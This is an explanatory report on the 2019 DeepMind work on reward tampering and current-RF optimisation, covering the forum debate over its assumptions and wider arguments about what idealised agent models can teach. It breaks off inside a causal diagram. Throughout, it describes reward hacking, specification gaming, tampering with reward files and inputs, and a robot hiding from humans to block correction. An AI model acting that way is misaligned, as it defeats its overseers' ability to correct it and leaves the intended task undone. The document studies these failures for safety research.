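# Whether partial solutions in simplified agent models help make reinforcement learning safe

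## The disagreement and the concepts needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act in ways that increase a number called the reward. A rule called the reward function calculates this number from information about the state of the world. A chess program gets reward for winning, and a factory robot might get it for assembling parts correctly. The designer hopes that a high reward will mean the job was done well. But the rule usually runs on a computer, and an agent that can reach that computer can increase its reward by changing the rule. Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task.

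In 2019 Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Marcus Hutter of DeepMind published *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post that accompanied a longer paper. They doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward function would work, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so they changed the agent's incentives instead. Their agent predicts the outcomes of its possible plans and scores them with its current reward function, even if that function would later change. They call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting its reward function, because it never uses the new function to score its plans. They prove this in a formal model.

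### The exchange under the post

One reader doubted that the result would carry over to real reinforcement learning. The commenter wrote that the model was "still not fully naturalized", because in it the actions that affect the agent's goals form a neatly labelled group, when in reality they are a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world. The commenter suspected that the right answer was "sophisticated common sense", but allowed that an ad hoc answer that mostly worked would still be "useful conceptual progress". This is probably Charlie Steiner, since Everitt addresses the commenter as Charlie. Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, the problem of getting machines to learn what people want.

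Everitt replied that the model is "naturalized in the relevant way". The agent chooses from a single set of actions, which change the environment and somehow do or don't result in reward. Researchers use labels such as "reward function" and "proper state" to distinguish the effects that the agent ought to exploit from those it ought not to. The agent itself needs only query access, meaning that it can query the reward function for the score a hypothetical situation would get. Everitt thought this would be easy to give to an agent embedded in its world. The labels help explain why the method works, because they make it possible to see that no causal path from action to reward runs through the reward function any more.

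The commenter had started from a broader complaint that "this same set of problems gets re-solved a lot", which might be a sign that the field was unhealthy. In the commenter's view, researchers understood some technical aspects of corrigibility (giving an agent no incentive to resist shutdown or changes to its goal made through proper channels) but got stuck wherever the solution required common sense about humans or AIs, so newcomers kept working on the same problems. But the commenter also thought that the field had perhaps not yet exhausted the five safety problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed for researchers to start experimenting on, and that elegant solutions to small problems might deepen everyone's understanding even where the full answer was out of reach.

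Others in the thread also found the central idea familiar. One described the paper's agent as "partially embedded" and thought the authors had spent many pages on a fairly simple idea that the forum had discussed in various forms for at least a decade. The same reader found it odd that the authors called their result perhaps surprising while conceding that it moved reinforcement learning closer to decision theory, where agents normally know their own utility function and the stability of such agents was an old topic. Everitt answered that he had not expected to surprise the forum. He was writing for reinforcement learning researchers, many of whom do find it surprising. Another reader welcomed DeepMind's publicity for these ideas but thought the authors were still too influenced by the reinforcement learning paradigm. In this reader's view, sums of rewards capture many preferences badly,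 and a game of one or two steps would have made the same points more simply.

In a longer defence, Everitt said he had spent several years trying to find out whether reinforcement learning could be made safe, or whether safe and very capable AI would need a rather different framework. He began by sorting the problems and asking which solution fitted each, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards that show what an agent has no incentive to influence. He found that each problem corresponded to an undesired path in such a graph, and that basically every solution removed that path. He agreed that solutions to reward function tampering had been around for quite some time, but they were scattered across many papers and formalisms, and he saw value in collecting them and giving experimenters somewhere to start.

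### Reinforcement learning in a small example

Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as a running example in their paper. A simple model of it could run in hours, with the office always in one of two states, messy or clean. Each hour the robot has two actions, sweep or idle. Sweeping makes a messy office clean with probability 0.8 and keeps a clean office clean. If the robot idles, a messy office stays messy and a clean one becomes messy with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for an hour that ends with a clean office and 0 otherwise.

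A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Starting from a messy office, the policy "always sweep" has an expected reward of 0.8 in the first hour, 0.96 in the second and 0.992 in the third, for a total of 2.752. The policy "always idle" earns 0. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding policies with a high expected total reward, usually by trial and error, because the agent does not know the probabilities at the start.

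This set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R. Many versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less. The agent then maximises the expected value of R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) and so on. In the example γ is 1, so later rewards are not discounted. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the office got messy doesn't affect how hard it is to clean.

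In the textbook version, R is a fixed function that no action can change. Everitt and colleagues make it part of the environment, where actions can change it. Suppose the robot's score comes from a settings file on the office computer, and the robot has a third action, which takes an hour and rewrites the file so that every later hour gives a reward of 10, whether the office is clean or messy. The state now has two parts, the condition of the office and the contents of the file. An ordinary agent that starts with the rewrite earns nothing in the first hour and 20 over the next two, compared with 2.752 for sweeping. Once the agent has learned what the file does, it will rewrite the file and the office will stay dirty.

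A current-RF agent scores the same futures using the file's current contents. A plan that begins with the rewrite loses an hour of sweeping, so it can score at most 0 + 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76. The agent therefore sweeps instead of rewriting the file. The file is as exposed as before, and only the way the agent compares plans has changed.

Everitt and colleagues hold that most reinforcement learning algorithms give the agent an incentive to tamper with its reward function, including those that learn step by step from a reward signal without explicit planning. In 2019 they wrote that agents were not yet capable of this kind of hacking in most environments. They were trying to anticipate the failure before anyone built an agent that could exploit such shortcuts.

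### Tampering, feedback and gaming

A reward can go wrong without any tampering. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for each mess it removes. The robot can then tip over a wastepaper basket, sweep up the contents and tip it over again. This is specification gaming, in which the agent scores well on a badly specified reward without interfering with the process that produces it. Google DeepMind (2020) describes it as exploiting a loophole in the specification, and attributes the fault to the designer's task specification rather than the learning algorithm. Before the robot did anything, the implemented reward function, which is the one actually running, already differed from the intended one, which would have expressed what the designer wanted.

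In reward tampering, the reward rule may have been good until the agent interfered with it. The clearest case is rewriting the settings file, which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their monthly salary. Everitt and colleagues point to a real bug in some Super Mario environments, where the right sequence of moves lets the player execute arbitrary code, which could in principle redefine the score. The agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs, leaving the rule alone but corrupting the information that goes into it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, that disables its own vision so that it finds none.

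Feedback tampering becomes possible when the reward function is learned from people's feedback. Nobody can write down everything that counts as a mess, so the designer might train the reward function on the office manager's comments and keep updating it. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the robot hides when humans are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. It thereby prevents a correction without touching the file or its camera. In the thread, Everitt matched these categories to a distinction made by another safety researcher, Abram Demski, between an easy and a hard problem of wireheading (an older word for much the same thing). By Everitt's own account, the easy problem is tampering with the reward function, and current-RF optimisation, the disputed method, solves it. Feedback tampering is the hard problem, for which the paper offers other remedies.

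Researchers use "reward hacking", "gaming" and "tampering" inconsistently. Everitt and colleagues treat gaming and tampering as types of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues also use "reward hacking" broadly, for any clever and easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts its spirit, and they list the blinded robot and the hiding robot together. Anthropic treats tampering as a form of specification gaming. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner gave tampering with one's own reward signal as an example of multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up a plan early to collect high reward later. It is most convenient to use "reward hacking" broadly, for unintended reward by any route, and to treat "tampering" and "gaming" as separate types of it.

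Some cases are hard to classify even with these terms defined. Another of the robots in *Concrete Problems* covers its messes with material that it cannot see through. If the rule is "no visible mess", the robot has satisfied a bad rule, which is gaming. If the rule is "no mess" and the camera is just the means of checking, the robot has corrupted an input, which is tampering. The robot moves identically in both cases, so the classification depends on where someone has drawn the boundary of the reward process. The commenter's objection was about who gets to draw it.

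### Two ways to be "not naturalised"

In a naturalised or embedded model, the agent, its goal and its feedback are ordinary parts of the world that the agent's actions can change. A model can fall short of this in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

A simplified model may place the agent outside its environment. In such a Cartesian model (named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances), the agent interacts with the environment only through fixed channels, one for actions and one for observations, and nothing in the environment can change how it thinks. The reader who wrote "partially embedded" was making this kind of point. The agent in the paper treats its reward function as a modifiable part of the environment, but it does not treat any other part of itself that way, including its memory and planning procedure.

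A model may also place the goal inside the world but assume that someone has marked off in advance which actions, or which parts of the world, affect it. This is the separation assumption, and whether a model makes it is independent of whether the model is Cartesian. An agent playing Super Mario is about as Cartesian as agents get, since it sees a screen and presses buttons, but the assumption fails because nobody has labelled the button sequences that would rewrite the score. A program could instead have its memory, planner and goal stored as files on the same machine, all open to its own actions, with the goal file labelled as the goal. That agent would be embedded, but the separation assumption would still hold for it.

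The commenter objected to the separation assumption. In the model, goal-affecting actions were "neatly labeled and separated", and the commenter wanted them mixed in with the agent's other actions. Moving the agent's memory and planner into the world would not address this objection.

Everitt's reply answers the complaint, at least for actions. In the office example, the rewrite looks like a special action because it has its own name. Suppose instead that the robot sometimes moves a desk to sweep beneath it, and this occasionally jolts the computer and corrupts the file. Nobody has labelled "move desk" as goal-affecting, but a current-RF agent doesn't need the label, because it scores what follows any action with the file as it stands when the agent chooses.

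But the agent does need to know what to query, and the reply is less convincing on this point. Everitt and colleagues illustrate their method with a small grid in which the agent brings rocks or diamonds to a goal area. Words in the grid determine which of the two earns reward, and the agent can push the words. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks, so the agent earns the most reward by pushing the word "reward" and collecting rocks. To give the agent query access, the designers tell it how the words describe the reward function, which they can do because they built the grid and know which squares hold the description. The mechanic comes from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which pushing words is a normal move. In the grid it counts as tampering only because a user outside the grid wanted diamonds and the designers decided which objects made up the reward description. The reward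 description is nearly as easy to identify on an office computer with a settings file. It is much harder to identify when the reward function lies partly in a trained neural network and partly in the manager's changing opinions. The objection still has force in that case, if it is made about parts of the world instead of actions.

### What the dispute turns on

The two sides talk past each other a little, because the thread runs together three questions that can have different answers.

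1. Does the proof depend on the separation assumption? Everitt says that the labels are for the analyst and that the method needs only query access. Against him, query access may bring the assumption back in, since somebody has to say which thing in the world is the reward function.
2. Does the lesson hold for trained systems? Everitt and colleagues expected that one could convert most model-based algorithms, which predict the consequences of actions before choosing, into current-RF optimisers relatively easily. They warned that model-free algorithms, which learn what to do without such predictions, might pose more of a challenge, and they left practical and scalable algorithms as the next step. A proof could be sound, and even free of the separation assumption, and still describe an agent that nobody trains.
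3. If the lesson does not hold, is a partial answer worth having? The commenter thought so, and this is the most interesting thing about the exchange, because the same person worried that the field was solving the same easy problems over and over. Everitt's case for partial answers is that sorting the failures tells a researcher which remedy removes which incentive. That could be useful to someone whose system satisfies none of the theorem's conditions, provided that the categories survive in systems where nobody has drawn the boundaries beforehand.

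## Arguments about what a simplified model can teach

Whether a partial answer is useful depends on what people can learn from a model they know is partly false. Safety researchers had argued about this for years before the 2019 post, mostly over the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied mathematical models of agents far more capable than any that existed. MIRI worked on some of the same problems as Everitt. Its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), for example, lists corrigibility first among six topics.

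### The argument from unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Poe guessed the trick, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion for another 47 years, but Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess program has to do.

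Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, tell this story because they want a similar foundation for AI in general. They think that understanding a system formally requires knowing exactly what problem it should solve and why this particular system will solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, but researchers can start stating the problem now. A theory of reliable decision-making would help even if it were too idealised to implement, because designers need concepts for judging the shortcuts that real systems take and would otherwise have to rely on intuition.

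The bluntest version of the argument, in the essay *Unbounded analysis*, is that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with a finite amount. The logic is hard to fault, since a programmer with too much computing power can always leave some of it idle. But it doesn't follow that a solution that works with infinite computing power carries over to the finite case, which is what a defender of the 2019 proof needs.

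The argument also covers only one kind of simplification, unlimited computing power. *Unbounded analysis* distinguishes this from what it calls unrealism, which includes agents that know their environment perfectly, take strict turns with it or exist outside it. It warns that results from unrealistic settings may not generalise. The separation assumption is unrealistic in this sense, so the argument about computing power doesn't justify it.

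Someone who studied only ideal agents would also be likely to overlook solutions that rely on an agent's weakness. For example, a weak robot that never discovers the settings file will not tamper with it. The logic still holds, because a programmer with infinite computing power could build the weak robot too.

Soares turned the argument into a way of choosing problems. In *MIRI's Approach* he asks what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. If they had a computer the size of Jupiter, and a box that displays a picture with questions about it and scores the answers, they would know how to write a program that answers very well. The program would treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box and discard those that contradict its observations. It would then choose the actions with the highest predicted score, weighting the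 remaining hypotheses by simplicity.

Soares adds that the box must be indestructible, because the program considers only the score that each hypothesis predicts, not the mechanism that produces it. If the program can break the box open, the highest-scoring plan will very likely alter the box so that it always gives the maximum score. Unlimited computing power does not remove this problem, called reward tampering, so by Soares's criterion it is a good subject for an idealised model. Everitt and colleagues in effect make the box breakable and change how the agent ranks its plans.

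Another of Soares's examples shows how much their agent still has to be given. He asks how one would program the Jupiter-sized computer to make as much diamond as possible. The program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own predictions, and keep finding them after it had learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write this part, even by brute force. The office robot has an easier task because it only runs its present settings file on each predicted future, but the file needs a description of the office. If the robot predicts only camera images, the file will score those images, and a plan to put a photograph of a clean office in front of the lens will score as well as a plan to sweep.

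### Models that nobody intends to build

A model can also be useful to people who don't plan to turn it into a design. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) take the term "exploratory engineering" from the engineer Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that physical law permits but nobody can yet build. For example, Alan Turing worked out what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. Muehlhauser and Hibbard extend the term to AI models that may never lead to a useful design. They cite as a precedent Butler Lampson's work in 1973, which used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem in computer security (how to stop a program from leaking the information it handles) and gave security researchers something definite to work on.

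Their main example is AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote the 2019 post. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but its specification is complete, so researchers can prove, for instance, that many agents of its type would seize control of their own reward signal. *Unbounded analysis* adds a social advantage: when a critic pointed out this failure, nobody could reply "Oh, I didn't mean that", because anyone could read the definition.

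AIXI's shortcomings are also useful because they lead to questions that researchers can work on. AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which, as Soares and Fallenstein explain, specifies which worlds a predictor should consider, how to weigh them and how to score the predictor. The predictor considers every computable world, favours simple ones, and is scored on how well it predicts the next observation. The theory assumes that the predictor is outside the world. If it is part of the world, only worlds that contain it are possible. The complaint that AIXI is unrealistic then becomes two mathematical questions, which nobody could answer: which worlds contain the predictor, and what "simple" should mean among them.

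In *Modeling versus Implementation*, a researcher who works with such models is fairly comfortable using them to predict why a safety plan won't work, but argues that concluding a plan will work also requires knowing that the model stays accurate as the agent becomes vastly more intelligent. The 2019 result includes both kinds of claim. The first is that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards tampering. This is a claim about failure, so it should transfer fairly well, provided that trained agents pursue reward at all, which some researchers deny. The model has to resemble the real system much more closely to support the second claim, that a current-RF agent has no incentive to tamper.

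A commenter under the post described a scale of how closely theory can match the code that runs. At one end, a theorem applies to the exact code. Next, the code differs from the algorithm in the theorem, but there are good arguments that the differences don't matter. Then come cases where the ideal algorithm only inspired the real one, which relies heavily on heuristics. AIXI is at the far end, where the only link is some reason to believe that real systems will share its properties. The commenter wanted safety work to stay as close to the code as possible, but someone replied that it was unrealistic to expect better than the two loosest positions.

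Where the 2019 result falls on this scale depends on the system. The theorem is quite close to the code of a robot that plans with an explicit model of its office and reads its reward rule from a file, but it is about as remote as AIXI from a large neural network trained by trial and error, with no separate planner and no such file.

### Taking the simplification away again

Philosophers of science have long asked how a false model can support true conclusions, as in this example from physics. *Unbounded analysis* compares one of MIRI's toy problems to firing a cannonball round a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. To circle at ground level at speed v, the ball needs an acceleration of v²/R towards the centre, where R is the Earth's radius. Gravity must supply that acceleration, so v² = gR, where g is gravity at the surface. With R = 6,371 km and g = 9.8 m/s², the ball travels at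 about 7.9 km/s and completes a lap in about 84 minutes.

No cannonball has ever done this, because air and hills would stop it. But the calculation can be repeated for an altitude of 400 km, where the International Space Station flies and there is very little air. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance r from the Earth's centre, so now v² = gR²/r, with r = 6,771 km. The speed falls to about 7.7 km/s and an orbit takes a little over 92 minutes, close to the station's actual period.

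Because the simple model leaves out the air and treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, it also implies that the ball will circle forever in the same plane. In reality, thin air drags the station down, so it has to fire engines now and then to regain height, and the bulge at the Earth's equator turns the plane of its orbit by about five degrees a day. The speed barely depends on these simplifications.

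Ernan McMullin described this practice in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). A scientist leaves complications out to make a problem manageable and puts them back later. McMullin argued that if the model has captured something real, putting them back improves its predictions, and the scientist can work out from the model where the corrections should go. He took this kind of success as evidence that the model does capture something real. If every correction has to come from outside the model and the predictions get no better, the model's original success may have been luck.

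Scientists intend to keep some simplifications, though. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg uses "Galilean" only for simplifications that scientists make for convenience and hope to undo. In minimalist idealisation, scientists include only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon and don't intend to add the rest. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several models that contradict one another, each good for some purposes, and don't expect to merge them.

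Much of the 2019 disagreement is about which of these describes the separation assumption. Everitt defends it on roughly minimalist grounds, because he thinks the messiness of real actions makes no difference to the causal path that the labels pick out. The commenter regards it as a convenience that someone will have to undo, and suspects that undoing it is the hard part. Everitt's larger project also partly resembles the multiple-models approach, since he draws a separate diagram for each kind of failure. This works well for comparing remedies, but leaves open whether one agent can use all of them together.

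Nancy Cartwright argues in *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics* (2007) that economists have few general principles, so they have to add a lot of artificial structure to their models before they can derive anything. For example, they may assume that all workers are identical or that the world lasts for two periods. Even a flawless derivation guarantees its conclusion only for a world with that structure, and the structure itself may produce the conclusion. Physicists have an advantage because they know how to combine a cause they have isolated with other causes. For example, they can add the forces of drag and gravity. Nobody has a comparable law for combining an incentive in a causal diagram with the tendencies a neural network learns in training, so Cartwright's concern applies to agent models at least as much as to economics.

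Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni offer a partial answer in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They recommend deriving the result again from models that share the causes of interest but differ in the assumptions added to make the mathematics work. If the result persists, probably no single one of those assumptions is producing it. This method doesn't replace observation, and it works only if the modellers vary the relevant assumption. In the office example, the current-RF robot would still gain nothing by rewriting the file if we changed the number of hours, the chance that sweeping succeeds, or the number of rooms. However many of these variations we tried, they wouldn't test the separation assumption, because the robot already has a labelled file in all of them.

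### Where abstractions leak

Programmers call an abstraction leaky when the details it should hide still affect the outcome. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, quote the programmer Joel Spolsky's rule that all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. The post *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning's notion of an agent is itself a leaky abstraction. False assumptions usually cause machine learning researchers little trouble because they are easy to enforce. For instance, researchers assume that training and test examples come from the same source, and they make this nearly true by drawing both at random from one fixed dataset. Such assumptions are harder to enforce for an agent that acts in the world.

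In a comment, the post's author names other abstractions that may need protecting. One is the idea of an intervention as an uncaused cause, which bears directly on Everitt's method. A causal influence diagram treats the agent's decision as something one can set freely to see what follows. But a real agent's decision has causes, including its hardware and training, and the agent's earlier actions may have affected some of them.

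Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment that shows how a simplified model can leave out features that matter, as does *MIRI's Approach*. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The algorithm would not have found this design on a simulated board that had only the features the simulation's designers thought relevant. The MIRI researchers conclude that testing in simulation is not enough and that designers also need a formal understanding of why a system works.

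But the experiment counts against formal models too, because a theorem about the simulated board would have left out the radio just as the simulation would. An optimiser tries possibilities until something scores well, and those possibilities may include whatever the modeller left out. The atmosphere does not search for errors in Newton's equations in this way, so the comparison with orbits fails here. A small omission that would make a physics forecast slightly less accurate can completely undo a safety guarantee.

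One reply is that a precise model makes its omissions easier to find. *Unbounded analysis* describes two ways a model can miss the difficulty. One is to simplify away the confusing part, as in a theory of self-improving agents that assumes each agent can simulate its successor exactly. The successor must then be smaller than the agent that builds it, so the theory leaves out the improvement it was meant to explain. The essay recommends stating exactly what is missing and making it a requirement for the next attempt. The commenter's 2019 objection did much the same for the separation assumption.

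The modeller may instead put the confusing part into a symbol that nobody knows how to compute. The essay describes a programmer who writes the parts of a chess program that show the board and accept moves, but puts off the part that works out how good a move is. The programmer doesn't notice that "the ideal goodness of a move" never specified anything until it is time to write that part. "The agent's current reward function" could turn out to be such a symbol when no settings file contains that function.

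*False assumptions and leaky abstractions* suggests another response, which is to build settings in which an assumption can fail instead of arguing about whether it will. Experimenters could put the reward file within an agent's reach, leave it unlabelled and see what happens. They could also study how to enforce an assumption that a safety argument needs, for example by keeping the reward process on a machine the agent can't reach. Even if Everitt and colleagues are right to doubt such barriers, a theorem that identifies what has to be isolated would help anyone building them.

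### Results that may never reach practice

A correct result may never help anyone build anything. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, published an unusually thorough assessment of MIRI's work. MIRI chose five recent results for review. Four technical advisers (including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah), seven professors and a graduate student shared the work of reviewing four of the results in detail. Two people reviewed the fifth after hearing it presented.

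The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. One clear exception was a paper co-written by Ramana Kumar, who later co-wrote the 2019 post. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

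Open Philanthropy itself supplies most of the reasons why the review is weaker evidence than it looks. It called its judgement of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, Paul Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted beforehand that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm doesn't tell us much. All five results were about reasoning and none was about tampering; four dealt with how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant, of $3.75 million over three years, but Open Philanthropy had already funded MIRI despite strong reservations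 and may still have had them.

Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the review, published his doubts in 2017. As Rice and Manheim report them, he thought that AIXI and Solomonoff's theory were closely related to MIRI's work but did not seem to have been applicable to any real AI system. He also thought that a complete theory of reasoning might be too demanding to use in practice. Dewey had studied such models himself, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard credit him with a 2011 result that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever in their environment generates their rewards.

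One answer to Dewey is that theories serve different purposes. Rice and Manheim found that defenders of MIRI's "highly reliable agent designs" had made four separate arguments, sometimes without saying which one they were making. Critics had often responded to a different argument from the one a defender was making.

| Argument | What the research has to deliver | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that helps with safety, with no claim to be the most important research | It might advance AI capabilities faster than safety |
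| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without an exact theory | Loose concepts are too many steps away from a real system, and other research also clears up confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory may not help with real systems |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | The same as for precise specification |

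Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory on it. Their example is the attempt to derive inflation and business cycles from individuals' preferences, by way of trade and markets. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for this. Readers of *MIRI's Approach* had made the related complaint that MIRI was obsessed with exact solutions. Soares replied that even AIXI cannot work out exactly what its environment is.

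The two sides of the 2019 exchange belong in different rows of the table. Everitt and colleagues' theorem resembles a small-scale precise specification, because it describes an agent that provably lacks one bad incentive. The commenter's claim of "useful conceptual progress" is about deconfusion, or perhaps only incidental utility. The commenter could therefore consistently reject the theorem as a guide to building agents and still value it. Dewey's criticism mostly doesn't apply to that more modest claim.

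However, deconfusion can be too slow. In a comment on *Modeling versus Implementation*, Manheim said that MIRI's researchers wanted to find out what they did not understand, and had not been planning to build agents from their theory. He said they gave up largely because the work went so slowly, and because they no longer expected to have time to build reliable systems after ones based on language models appeared. His account partly supports the advisers' warning about deep learning, although MIRI's programme was far more ambitious than an analysis of tampering.

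Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher quoted in a discussion of *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, still argued for funding such research. She reasoned that nobody knows which assumptions about future AI are right, so it makes sense to support groups with different assumptions, and no other group shared MIRI's combination. That is a good reason for a funder to spread its money, but it gives no way to tell afterwards whether a particular result was useful.

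### Five tests of useful partial progress

"Conceptual progress" is easy to claim, so it helps to say in advance what would count. The five tests below are original to this report, but each addresses an argument above.

1. **It separates problems that people had confused.** Shannon separated the question of what a chess program must do from the question of how to do it quickly. In the office, rewriting the settings file and hiding from the manager both lead to unearned reward, and a good model should show that they need different remedies. If the remedy turns out to be the same whichever name we use, the model has only added vocabulary.

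2. **It shows which assumption carries the result.** The cannonball circles for ever because the model has no air. Someone who understands the 2019 theorem should likewise be able to say what fails if the agent queries the wrong thing, or predicts the future badly. This is Cartwright's worry in the form of a task for the modeller.

3. **The result survives when someone removes the separation.** The variation has to be in the disputed assumption, so different room sizes don't count. The result may survive in a weaker form. An agent that tampers less often, or only when it misidentifies its reward function, would be a partial success, and it would matter how much protection remained.

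4. **It predicts or improves the behaviour of trained systems.** Dewey looked for cases of this and did not find them. A prediction should come before the experiment and be specific enough to fail. An improvement should show up against a similar system without the remedy, and the system should still do its job, since a robot that never moves will not tamper either.

5. **Researchers would not have found the improvement as easily without it.** This is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun history. Soares concedes in *MIRI's Approach* that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal understanding of probability theory. If engineers would have made the settings file read-only after the first incident, the theorem deserves little credit for that fix. It deserves more if it led them to a remedy that they had no reason to try, or warned them of a failure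 before it happened.

A result does not need to pass all five. For the conceptual progress the commenter had in mind, it is enough to distinguish problems that had been confused and find the crucial assumption, and a theorist can do both on paper. Claiming that the result helps make reinforcement learning safe requires evidence from trained systems, which could exist even if the theorem fails without the separation it assumes.

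## A proof that an agent need not tamper with its reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper behind the blog post, Everitt and Hutter looked for changes to an agent's objective that would remove the incentive to tamper however capable the agent became. They studied incentives because these indicate what an agent will do as its abilities grow, though they acknowledge that a real agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and chance. A later peer-reviewed version with the same title, revised in 2021, added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors. It examines when tampering is an instrumental goal, which is something an agent pursues because it helps with its main objective.

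### The standard objective and the current-RF objective

The model is a Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function. Its state consists of the reward parameter Θ (theta), which holds the contents of the reward function, and the proper state S, which holds everything else. In the office, Θ is the contents of the settings file, and S includes the condition of the rooms and the robot's position. Both can change from one hour to the next. The reward at time k is R(Sₖ; Θₖ), the score that the file's contents at time k give the state of the office at that time.

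Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid that has no words to push. One tile sets the reward for each diamond in the goal area, and another sets the reward for each rock. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips its sign by stepping on the tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond tile starts at +1 and the rock tile at −1. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the agent earns 1 − 1 = 0. After stepping on the rock tile, it earns 2 for the same arrangement. The agent therefore gets the most reward by flipping the rock tile and filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds.

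A standard agent at time t, planning up to time m, picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-RF agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₜ).

The two agents' objectives differ only in the subscript on Θ. The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time, while the current-RF agent scores all of them with the current reward function.

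Suppose the office robot has three hours to set out chairs in a hall. The settings file gives a reward of 1 for each hour in which the robot adds a row and −1 for each hour in which it removes one. Adding rows for all three hours gives a total of 3. The robot could instead spend the first hour rewriting the file to give a reward of 10 for every later hour in which the robot does nothing. The standard agent compares 3 with 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 and rewrites the file. The current-RF agent scores both futures with the original file, which gives no reward for rewriting or idling. It therefore compares 3 with 0 and sets out chairs.

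In general, two plans that produce the same chairs in every hour have the same current-RF sum, even if they leave different things in the file. This is because the only version of the file used in the sum is Θₜ, its contents at time t, which nothing the agent does from then on can change. Changing the file therefore cannot raise the score by itself, and it lowers the score if it uses up working time.

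Everitt and Hutter credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their goal. They add that the idea clearly relies on query access to the reward function.

Planning is not enough to get this protection. Many planning agents learn to predict their reward from past rewards. If such an agent steps on the reward tiles a few times by accident, an accurate predictor will learn that flipping them brings high reward, and the agent will start to prefer plans that flip them. Everitt and Hutter point out that maximising predicted reward looks deceptively similar to maximising the reward given by the current reward function. To get the second, a designer has to connect the planner directly to that function.

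### What a diagram can and cannot prove

Everitt and Hutter check their argument with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for the rewards that the agent adds up. A solid arrow means one thing may influence another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains only by influencing what lies upstream of a reward. It therefore has an incentive to tamper with the file only if a path of arrows runs from a decision through the file to a reward.

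For the first hour, the relevant parts of the two diagrams look like this:

```
Standard agent:      A₁ → S₂ → R₂
                     A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

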